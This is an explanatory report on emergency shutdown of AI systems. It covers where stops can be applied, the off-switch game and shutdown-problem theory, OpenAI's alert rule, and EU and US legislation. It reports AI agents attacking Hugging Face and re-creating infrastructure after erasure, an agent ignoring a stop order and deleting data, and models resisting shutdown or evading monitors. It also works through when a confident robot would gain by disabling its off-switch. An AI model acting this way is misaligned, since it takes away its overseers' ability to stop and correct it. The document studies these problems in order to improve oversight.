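| Can they find the machines? | Yes | Only some of them | Yes |
| Is it safe to stop? | Mostly | Usually, but some work may be left half done | Only with a replacement ready |

### A chatbot, an agent and a power grid

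A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can stop it easily. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable. Cloud platforms, which rent out computing and host models for other businesses, also have gentler options. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a platform can slow a customer's requests, suspend that customer, retire one version of a model or, in a catastrophe, close altogether. So far, four vendors offer some of these options.

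Noticing the harm is harder, because if a chatbot gives some voters the wrong closing time for the polls, nothing alerts the developer, who may learn of it only after the election. Stopping a chatbot can also affect far more people than necessary. When the American government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on 1 July. Customers lost a useful tool for nearly three weeks, but they could use other models.

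An agent is more complicated because it acts through other people's software, but this also gives people a way to stop it. As Perez explains, a model that decides to send an email only produces a request, which an ordinary program with access to the account has to carry out. People can stop that program by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a product that works this way. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the product's operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

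Suppose, though, that an agent has an email account with one company, rents a server from another and has hired a freelancer through a third. Closing the email account leaves the server running and the freelancer working. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. OpenAI ran into this problem shortly before its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says its engineers rebuilt a piece of shared software in early July 2026, which happened to erase the message board the agents had set up in it, but the agents had a new one by 8 July.

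An agent can also be too easy to stop. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights. An agent that anybody can stop is open to sabotage, so it has to check who is giving the order.

The main problem with stopping an AI system that controls a power grid is what happens afterwards. Operators know where the control system is and would quickly notice a sudden fault. But supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so switching off the system that balances them could black out a region. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to stop a system but be unable to use them in practice because it has no workable alternative. They recommend independent backup systems, staff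 who can still do the work themselves, and rehearsals of the changeover. All of these cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

Stopping an AI system affects every service that depends on it. A backup helps only if it doesn't have the same fault. A second copy of the same model would keep a power grid running if a server failed, but if the model itself were at fault, the copy would probably make the same mistakes.

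Perez tried to find out how often anyone stops a harmful system, using two language models from different laboratories to classify about 1,400 reports in the public AI Incident Database. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody often had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to do so, whereas with vehicles, robots and agents, people mostly lacked the technical means. The 80 per cent figure probably makes stops look rarer than they are, because a system stopped before it does harm is less likely to end up in a database of harms.

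### Where to intervene

People can stop an AI system at several levels, from the chips and power supply up to the software and networks it uses. At each level, Feldgoise and colleagues identify an "intervention owner", who has the technical control to carry out a stop and may not be the system's developer. Stops at each level can be narrow or broad. In the table, the network and hardware examples come from Feldgoise and colleagues, and the others come from *Beyond Training* and Axios.

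| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's permissions | Halt one request | Block a whole company account |
| Access to the model | Suspend one customer | Retire a version for everyone |
| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses from one another |
| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data centre |

The right level of emergency stop depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block their address or access to the model without affecting other customers. If an agent has escaped without its developer's knowledge, different companies may have to coordinate several broad stops at once.

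Feldgoise and colleagues suggest questions to answer before ordering a stop. Where is the incident coming from? Which measure or combination of measures would end it with the least disruption? Who controls those measures, and how can they be reached? How will anyone check that the stop has worked? In July 2026 Hugging Face stopped the agents on its own servers without knowing where the incident was coming from, and the agents carried on elsewhere.

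These questions weaken the main attraction of an emergency stop, which is that it needs no diagnosis. Choosing a narrow stop requires knowing a great deal, including which agent is responsible and which accounts it uses. Without that knowledge, people have to stop more than necessary. A company that can't tell which of its 1,000 agents is causing trouble can still end it by stopping all of them, but this also interrupts the 999 that were doing useful work. That is acceptable if the agents are sorting documents but may not be if they are running hospitals.

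Sienicki and Sienicki describe the usual response as detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and intervening. An automatic limit can save time by acting on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause, as when a bank freezes a card after an unusual purchase. A study that Perez cites found that agents often go wrong through a series of small, sensible-looking steps, and that a simple monitor caught about 95 per cent of violations, on average nearly four steps in advance. A program can pause an agent in that time, but a person can seldom read the file and decide what to do.

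Some proposals would build the stop into the hardware. One, described to Hall by Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, is a signal that every chip in a data centre must receive each minute to keep working. The authorities would stop the chips by ceasing to send it. This helps when nobody can reach the machines, but a fault in the signal would also shut down everything that depended on the chips. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a related operating licence for chips. According to Axios, it thinks the countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every one. Vermeer considers a worldwide stop almost impossible for now, but thinks local ones could have dealt with the incidents so far.

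### The off-switch game

All these measures are easier to use if the AI system doesn't interfere, but some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the idea that some subgoals are useful for almost any goal. Staying on is one of them. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a system given almost any task has a reason to avoid being shut down.

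*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would have a reason to leave its off-switch alone. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but it doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human, and it has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off-switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

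| The robot's choice | If the human would allow the action | If the human would switch the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is then worth, on average,

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

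Switching itself off is better, at 0. But suppose the human always knows whether the action is good. If the robot waits, the human will allow a good action and prevent a bad one, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot leaves its off-switch alone because it can learn from the human's decision whether its action would be good. If the human switches it off, the action must have been bad, and a robot whose goal is to do what is best for the human has lost nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

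Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human judges wrongly 10 per cent of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) = 4.6,

which is still much better than acting or switching off. But now suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good. Acting at once is worth

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−20) = 9.7,

and waiting for the fallible human is worth

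0.99 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 0.1 × (−20) = 8.89.

The robot now does better by disabling its off-switch, because the human would more often block a good action than prevent a bad one. If the human never made mistakes, waiting would still be better, with a value of 9.9. In this example, the robot stops deferring to the human once it puts the chance that the action is good at about 95 per cent or higher. If it puts that chance below about 18 per cent, it switches itself off without asking.

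The general formula for the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

E is the average over the robot's beliefs about U, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative, either acting or switching off. The robot waits if Δ is positive. In the example, Δ is 4.6 when the robot is 60 per cent sure and −0.81 when it is 99 per cent sure.

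If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², the formula becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

The variance σ² measures the robot's uncertainty. The term E[π′(U)] measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the action being good, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait, as long as the human is at least somewhat sensible. If the human presses the switch at random, the robot learns nothing and has no reason to wait.

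Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a robot should not defer to a human. A self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery, and it would be irresponsible to give the child an off-switch. But a machine might wrongly put an adult in the same category.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a balance in which a robot that is too certain has less reason to let an irrational human switch it off, while one that is too uncertain keeps asking and gets little done. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people reason imperfectly, a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch, and an uncertain one still might.

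The game has only one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, investigate for itself and then decide. The assumption about the robot's goal matters even more. The robot defers because its goal is to do what is best for the human, and it is uncertain what that is. A model trained to please its grader, as one version of OpenAI's o3 seemed to be, might be quite certain of its goal, and the game's result would then give it no reason to defer. The game describes a goal that would make a machine safe to switch off, but not how to train a machine to have that goal.

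### Learning from interruptions, and the shutdown problem

A machine that learns by trial and error may also learn the wrong lesson from being stopped. If a delivery robot earns a reward for each parcel and a worker halts it whenever it reaches a busy crossing, it may learn to avoid the worker, because stops reduce its deliveries. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem, called safe interruptibility, in 2016. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise the work, Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as temporarily forcing the robot to behave differently. They showed that if interruptions are not too frequent, certain learning methods still find the best way to do the task. These methods can work out the value of one course of action while following another. Other methods can learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them. The result concerns what a machine learns, so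 it doesn't rule out that a machine that plans ahead would find reasons to avoid being stopped.

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks whether anyone can design an agent that shuts down when a person presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The button is a fallback in case developers can't reliably make agents do what people want. Thornley proves three theorems about agents that satisfy some innocent-looking conditions. Roughly, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. And an agent patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to influence the button later, with more patient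 agents making larger sacrifices. A developer who wants an agent to work on a project for months therefore needs the agent to be patient, but that same patience makes it worthwhile for the agent to interfere with its button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the theorems leave out what happens when somebody asks the agent to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that continuing could do serious harm, which an agent that cares about harm should take into account. This resembles the reasoning in the off-switch game and has the same weakness, because it works only if the agent cares enough about people or their wishes. Thorstad accepts this but thinks that people who fear catastrophe must show that agents will care too little.

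Thorstad also argues that making agents indifferent to shutdown can greatly reduce their performance. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simulated agents to have no preference about how long they run. In one example with two coins to collect, an agent has two moves but can press a button to get three more moves. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. An indifferent agent chooses at random between a short and a long run, so it collects fewer on average. It would choose at random even if the long run offered a thousand coins. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist being stopped, which is the point in dispute.

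Another approach is to make obeying a stop more important than anything else. Perez reports that Alessio Benavoli and colleagues have proved that an ordinary scale of values can't express this rule. If an agent loses 1,000 points for disobeying, it still gains by disobeying to finish a task worth 2,000, and raising the penalty only raises the reward needed to outweigh it. Designers would instead have to rank obedience above every other goal, however much is at stake. The surrounding equipment would still have to cope when the agent stopped. Perez concludes that people shouldn't rely on the agent's cooperation and should put the controls where the agent can't change them.

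### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the July attack, OpenAI clarified its rules on when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. An automatic alert now pages researchers and security engineers when a monitor detects that a model has done something misaligned or dangerous. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

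This rule requires an engineer who isn't sure what an alert means to stop the agents rather than let them keep working during the investigation. Under the new rule, the OpenAI team that noticed the message board in May would have had to rule out danger to keep the runs going, but only if a monitor had rated the behaviour as severe.

Thirty minutes is fast enough for an incident that unfolds over days, as the attack on Hugging Face did. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a person with thirty minutes to decide could not have stopped it in time. For such cases, a company needs the automatic shutdown that OpenAI is working towards, or limits that prevent the agent from deleting the data.

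The rule also depends on how accurate the monitors are. If a laboratory runs 10,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 1,000, staff have ten false alarms a day to check. At one in 20, they have 500, and they must either pause a lot of harmless work or begin dismissing alerts without looking. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but let more real problems through. A test by Anthropic suggests that monitors already miss problems. Axios reports that Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past a monitor ten times each, and the monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and missed half of the attacks every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so everyday misbehaviour may be easier to catch.

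OpenAI has also paused work before any harm occurred. In August 2026 it said it had paused some training for two weeks, the first time it had done so for safety reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had committed in that framework to pause development at this level until it had better protections. A company that delays a model in training loses time and money, but it doesn't interrupt anyone who relies on the model. Perez compared the published safety frameworks of the leading developers and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running.

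A company may also have little reason to use a stop, even one that works well. Vermeer told Hall that this is true even when a stop is trivial to build, because shutting down a system disrupts business and helps competitors. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, thinks companies have to decide in advance how they will respond. A written rule such as OpenAI's makes it easier for an engineer to stop an expensive run at three in the morning. But OpenAI wrote the rule and can change it, which is one reason legislators have proposed shutdown powers of their own.

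### Switching off and deleting

An off-switch stops an AI system without deleting it, so people can restart it later, although the term "kill switch" suggests that the system is gone for good. OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model behind the July attack and did not report deleting them. Keeping a model lets investigators study what went wrong and its owner restart it if the alarm was false.

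A reversible stop is also easier to justify on weak evidence. A simple rule is to stop a system if

probability of harm × size of harm > cost of stopping.

Suppose a model might be about to do $100 million of damage. If suspending it for a day costs $1 million, suspension is worthwhile whenever the chance of the damage is above 1 per cent. If deleting it would destroy $1 billion of work, deletion isn't worthwhile even when the damage is certain. Most ordinary threats justify suspending a model but not deleting it, so an off-switch is usually enough.

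For an extraordinary threat, the harm is so large that what is lost by deleting the model hardly matters. Storing a copy is a risk because someone could steal it or a later owner could restart it. Deletion removes this risk only if nobody has another copy, and a model that had escaped might have made copies.

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon argue that the distinction between suspending and deleting an AI system could one day matter in court. Yoshua Bengio, the Microsoft executive Mustafa Suleyman and others oppose legal rights for AI, partly because they fear rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon reply that rights might block deletion but not suspension. They are writing about possible future systems that the law might recognise as natural persons, the category that includes human beings. They don't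 think present language models qualify, and they don't recommend building machines that would.

They assume that such a system would have a right to continue existing, much like a person's right to life. Deleting the system would end its existence, but suspending it while saving its weights and current state would only restrict its liberty. Courts already allow restrictions on people's liberty when public safety requires them, for example in quarantine, involuntary psychiatric commitment and detention before trial. Suspension would arguably be milder than any of these, because a detained person lives through the detention and ages, while a suspended system experiences nothing.

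Courts that balance one right against another usually look for the least restrictive measure that achieves the aim. If a temporary suspension would protect people, it would be much easier to justify than deletion. Alexander and Simon would let a trusted monitoring system suspend a dangerous AI first and have a board of humans and AI persons hear the case afterwards, so the hearing wouldn't delay an emergency stop. An agent appointed in advance would speak for the suspended system, and the decision would be open to appeal and regular review.

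They also suggest that such a guarantee could make a system less inclined to resist, because it would lose less by being switched off if it could count on being restarted. This goes beyond the original off-switch game, in which the robot cares only about the human and loses nothing by being switched off. The argument would apply to a system that valued its own future and believed the promise, but such a system might also notice that people had broken similar promises before.

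Some stops would not count as suspension under this argument. Cutting the power to a data centre leaves the stored weights intact but can erase the working memory of whatever was running. If the law protected that memory too, engineers would have to save it before shutting the system down, and in an emergency they might not have time.

Alexander and Simon accept that an endless suspension amounts to deletion. A system suspended for a fault could return once engineers had fixed it. But a system that could threaten humanity might fail every review because nobody could show that it was safe to restart. The reviews would leave open the possibility that better safety methods would one day allow it to run again, but a court might eventually have to decide whether that possibility was real.

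## Emergency stops in law: triggers, thresholds and who decides

A company can stop its own model for any reason. A government that wants to stop a company's model needs legal authority, and the law usually names a trigger, which is the event or amount of harm that permits or requires the stop. The choice of trigger shows which threats lawmakers had in mind. A trigger of ten deaths is sensible if they expect something like an industrial accident, but not if they expect the first serious failure to be too severe to recover from.

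Lawmakers can base a trigger on damage, behaviour or capability. A damage trigger applies once an AI system has killed people or cost a certain sum. A behaviour trigger applies when a model shows a warning sign, such as hiding its actions from a monitor, even if it has hurt nobody. A capability trigger depends on what a model could do. Damage triggers work for ordinary threats, because society can act after one accident to prevent the next, but they come too late for an extraordinary threat.

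### Europe's stop button

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 explicitly requires a way to stop some AI systems. Under Article 14, companies must design "high-risk" systems so that a person can oversee them and bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of its use, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit, assisting judges or helping to run the electricity supply. The requirement can therefore cover a small program but not a frontier model that only writes poems.

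Article 14 sets no trigger for an emergency stop. The person overseeing the system decides when to stop it, and the aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which are mostly ordinary threats. A recruiter who notices that a program rejects every applicant over fifty can stop it without proving anything to anyone. The article also requires that overseers can stay alert to automation bias, because someone who trusts the system too much will not stop it.

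Most of the rules for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

The Act has separate rules for the most capable models. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Article 14's button does not apply to the model as such, but the European Commission can demand safety measures if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, and it can have a model restricted, withdrawn from the market or recalled. It has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026. The rules can apply before any harm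 occurs, so they are much closer to a capability trigger.

Taking a model off the European market doesn't necessarily switch it off, since it could keep running in a data centre in Texas. The market rules also don't fit a model that a company never meant to sell, like the research model behind most of the agents in the July attack. So the EU covers both kinds of threat in one statute but provides different remedies for them, with a literal stop button only for ordinary threats.

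### California's vetoed bill and the law that replaced it

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers, before training a model, to build in the ability to shut it down completely. It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. It aimed to prevent mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that an AI system committed with little human oversight.

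The bill left the decision to stop largely to the developer, who had to write down the conditions for a shutdown in advance. The state's Attorney General could go to court, but no official could order a stop on their own authority. Developers also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions or in dangerous settings. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. In effect, he objected that a bill aimed at extraordinary threats left out many ordinary ones.

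A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure and has no shutdown requirement. Despite the complaint about size, it applies to developers of models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Covering internal use matters because a model can escape before it is sold.

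Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's Attorney General is responsible for enforcing the act through civil penalties.

SB 53's weakness is its definition of an incident. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. A separate provision covers models that deceive their own developer to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the attack met each of those conditions. Two months after the attack, Newsom asked for a wider definition.

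### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) introduced a federal bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the attack. Lieu said in August that Congress had to pass it that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). It had not become law by 23 November, when the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reported that none of the three shutdown proposals in the United States had been enacted.

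The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the text that Lieu published, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. It applies only if the company offers the system to others through a hosted service or a similar channel and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would revise these definitions within 90 days and then every year. Regular revisions are useful because computing gets cheaper, so a fixed dollar threshold would gradually exclude more capable systems.

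The revenue test keeps the burden off small firms, but a company's revenue last year is a poor guide to how dangerous its newest model is. A company that has spent billions on a model but sold nothing falls outside the definition. A developer that only publishes weights for others to download might also fall outside it, though no company could shut down those copies anyway.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, to end users' access, to suspend a particular account, and to shut the system down. The Secretary could order such steps after a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

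- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

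Only one of the four triggers depends on damage, measured in deaths and dollars, and press reports have concentrated on it. The other three depend on behaviour and require no minimum harm. They fit the fear that a dangerous system will give a few warnings before it does something irreversible.

The reporting triggers are also very broad. Summer Yue's email agent ignored an order to stop, and if it was running on a covered company's model, that company might have had to report the deleted inbox to the Secretary of Homeland Security. As an invented example, suppose a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and one in a million pursues an unintended goal. The company would have to report ten incidents a day, each within 15 days of learning of it, and officials could easily miss a serious one among them.

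The bill's damage trigger of $100 million is low by the standards of the catastrophe literature. Apollo's researchers put the border of a national-level loss at about $1.4 billion, a score of 62 on their logarithmic scale. The bill's trigger scores 54, compared with 59 for SB 1047's $500 million and 61 for SB 53's $1 billion. All three lie in the range from which a country recovers. These are minimums, so larger disasters count too, but a government that waits for the minimum before acting is relying on the damage not going far beyond it.

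Misuse does not fit the bill's wording well. If an attacker used a model to help make a pathogen, the developer would not have intended the help, but the attacker would have caused the deaths, so officials and judges could disagree about whether this was conduct "of such technology". The bill covers small-scale misuse, such as fraud, more directly, because it requires companies to be able to suspend an account that poses a risk of breaking the law or the terms of service.

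Despite its title, the bill describes an off-switch. An order would be reversible because the company would have to preserve the model's weights and its records.

### Would it have covered the incidents that inspired it?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to that summer's attack on Hugging Face and to the Commerce Department's use of export law in June against Anthropic's newest models. The bill's emergency power might not have applied to either event.

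Each of the four kinds of incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The exception protects researchers who need to provoke bad behaviour on purpose. But OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could have argued that no covered incident had occurred. The government could have replied that another company's servers are outside any test, even if the attack began during one, and that seems the better reading. Still, an emergency law shouldn't leave such a basic question for a court to settle after the emergency.

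In the June case, the government acted before anything had gone wrong. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's model Fable 5. That discovery is evidence of a danger, but the bill requires the Secretary to determine that an incident "has occurred". Some supporters describe a different rule. Brad Carson, of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

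The bill uses the words "credible risk" in a passage about the technical abilities the Secretary might require companies to have. Moving them into the emergency power would close the gap and would also let an official stop a product based on a prediction.

### California tries again

Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. The order gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a "kill switch" for frontier models whose effectiveness an independent organisation would continually verify. It also asked for a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover the recent losses of control. Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new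 AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill the governor had vetoed two years before.

The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", came out on 18 November. According to the summary in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), it recommends that companies develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would use that power when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). Refusal is an unusual trigger. It leaves the first attempt to the company's engineers, who usually know best how to stop their own model, but it causes delay because somebody has to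 ask them and wait for the answer.

Another recommendation would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office defines as a model designing its own successor without human input. The trigger is a capability, and the threat is extraordinary, since preventing fraud would not require such a cap. But the same report also proposes baseline safety standards for all AI developers, not only the largest, which partly addresses Newsom's earlier complaint about SB 1047.

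The recommendations are not law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing AI companies, wanted Newsom to call a special session before then. The independent verifiers are not ready either, as the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving them.

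| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What leads to a stop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Enacted, main duties postponed | No fixed trigger | The person overseeing the system |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | In force | Serious concern about a model's risk, or breach of the rules | European Commission |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Conditions the developer wrote in advance | Developer |
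| SB 53 | In force | Nothing, since it requires only disclosure and reports | Nobody |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House | Damage or warning behaviour that has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| California's 2026 recommendations | Proposed | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | State of California |

### What a stop has to be worth

Like suspending or deleting a model, an emergency stop is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, so the best trigger depends on both amounts. In a hypothetical case, a full stop of a widely used model costs its customers $50 million, and a partial slowdown costs them $500,000. Assume for the moment that either one would prevent the harm completely.

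| Measure | Cost | Pays against a $5 million loss | Pays against a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial slowdown | $500,000 | Above 10% | Above 0.0005% |
| Full stop | $50 million | Never | Above 0.05% |

Even if the $5 million loss were certain, a full stop would cost ten times as much as it saved. A stop to prevent the $100 billion loss would break even at a probability of one in 2,000. The two losses therefore need different triggers. If officials stop the model whenever harm is likely, they will shut down hospitals' software over trivial faults and ignore a small chance of disaster.

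A slowdown wouldn't usually prevent a disaster completely, of course. Suppose it prevents only a fifth of the expected loss. Against the $100 billion threat it then pays above 0.0025 per cent, and the full stop becomes the better choice when its extra protection is worth its extra cost:

probability × 0.8 × $100 billion > $49.5 million,

which means above about 0.06 per cent. So officials should leave the model alone while the danger is tiny, slow it down as the evidence grows, and stop it well before a disaster becomes likely. This is the case for a graduated response. Against the $5 million loss, the weaker slowdown pays only above 50 per cent, and suspending a single account would probably be better still.

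A low threshold for emergency stops leads to many false alarms. If a government stops models whenever the chance of a $100 billion loss reaches one in 2,000, then 1,999 of every 2,000 stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. At $50 million per stop, the policy is still just worthwhile, since 2,000 stops cost $100 billion and prevent one loss of the same size. But officials would lose their jobs before they had ordered a dozen unnecessary stops. Legislators therefore tend to demand visible harm before they allow drastic action, even where the expected losses justify acting earlier.

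Behaviour triggers offer a way out, because a warning sign can change the probability a great deal. Suppose one model in 10,000 is dangerous, and that every dangerous model conceals its actions from monitors at some point, while only 1 per cent of harmless models do. Before any concealment the risk is 0.01 per cent, too low for a full stop. After it the risk is

0.0001 ÷ (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1 per cent,

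about 20 times what a full stop requires, though nobody has come to harm. The result depends on how often harmless models do the same thing. If half of them do, concealment tells officials almost nothing, and the risk stays at about 0.02 per cent. Nobody has good figures for this, and a legislature that writes "conceals" into a statute is guessing at them.

Governments can also reduce the cost of a stop by requiring backups. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a sudden government order could interrupt any business that depends on a single model, unless it can switch to another at once. If backups cut the cost of the full stop from $50 million to $5 million, the stop is worth ordering when the chance of the harm it would prevent is as low as one in 20,000. The federal bill would have the Secretary consider the risk to critical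 infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move operations to a backup system or an earlier version.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

The export controls of June 2026 showed that the American government could already force a model offline. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it.

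Lieu (2026) makes the same complaint in *AI is already too powerful*, arguing that Washington had to improvise with a trade law that offered nothing between inaction and a worldwide shutdown, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". This is a good argument for having some procedure. But the bill amends only the Homeland Security Act and leaves the export power in place, so a future administration that couldn't meet the new trigger could use the export power again.

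The legal dispute was still open in October, when Frazier (2026) and Lisa Klaassen wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by Lawfare, that it was "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The federal bill does give the decision to a specific official, the Secretary of Homeland Security, who acts through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. But the bill doesn't require the consent of those consulted, and all these officials serve the same president. A president with a grudge against a company would need only one of them to find that its model had pursued an unintended goal, which most large models probably do somewhere every day.

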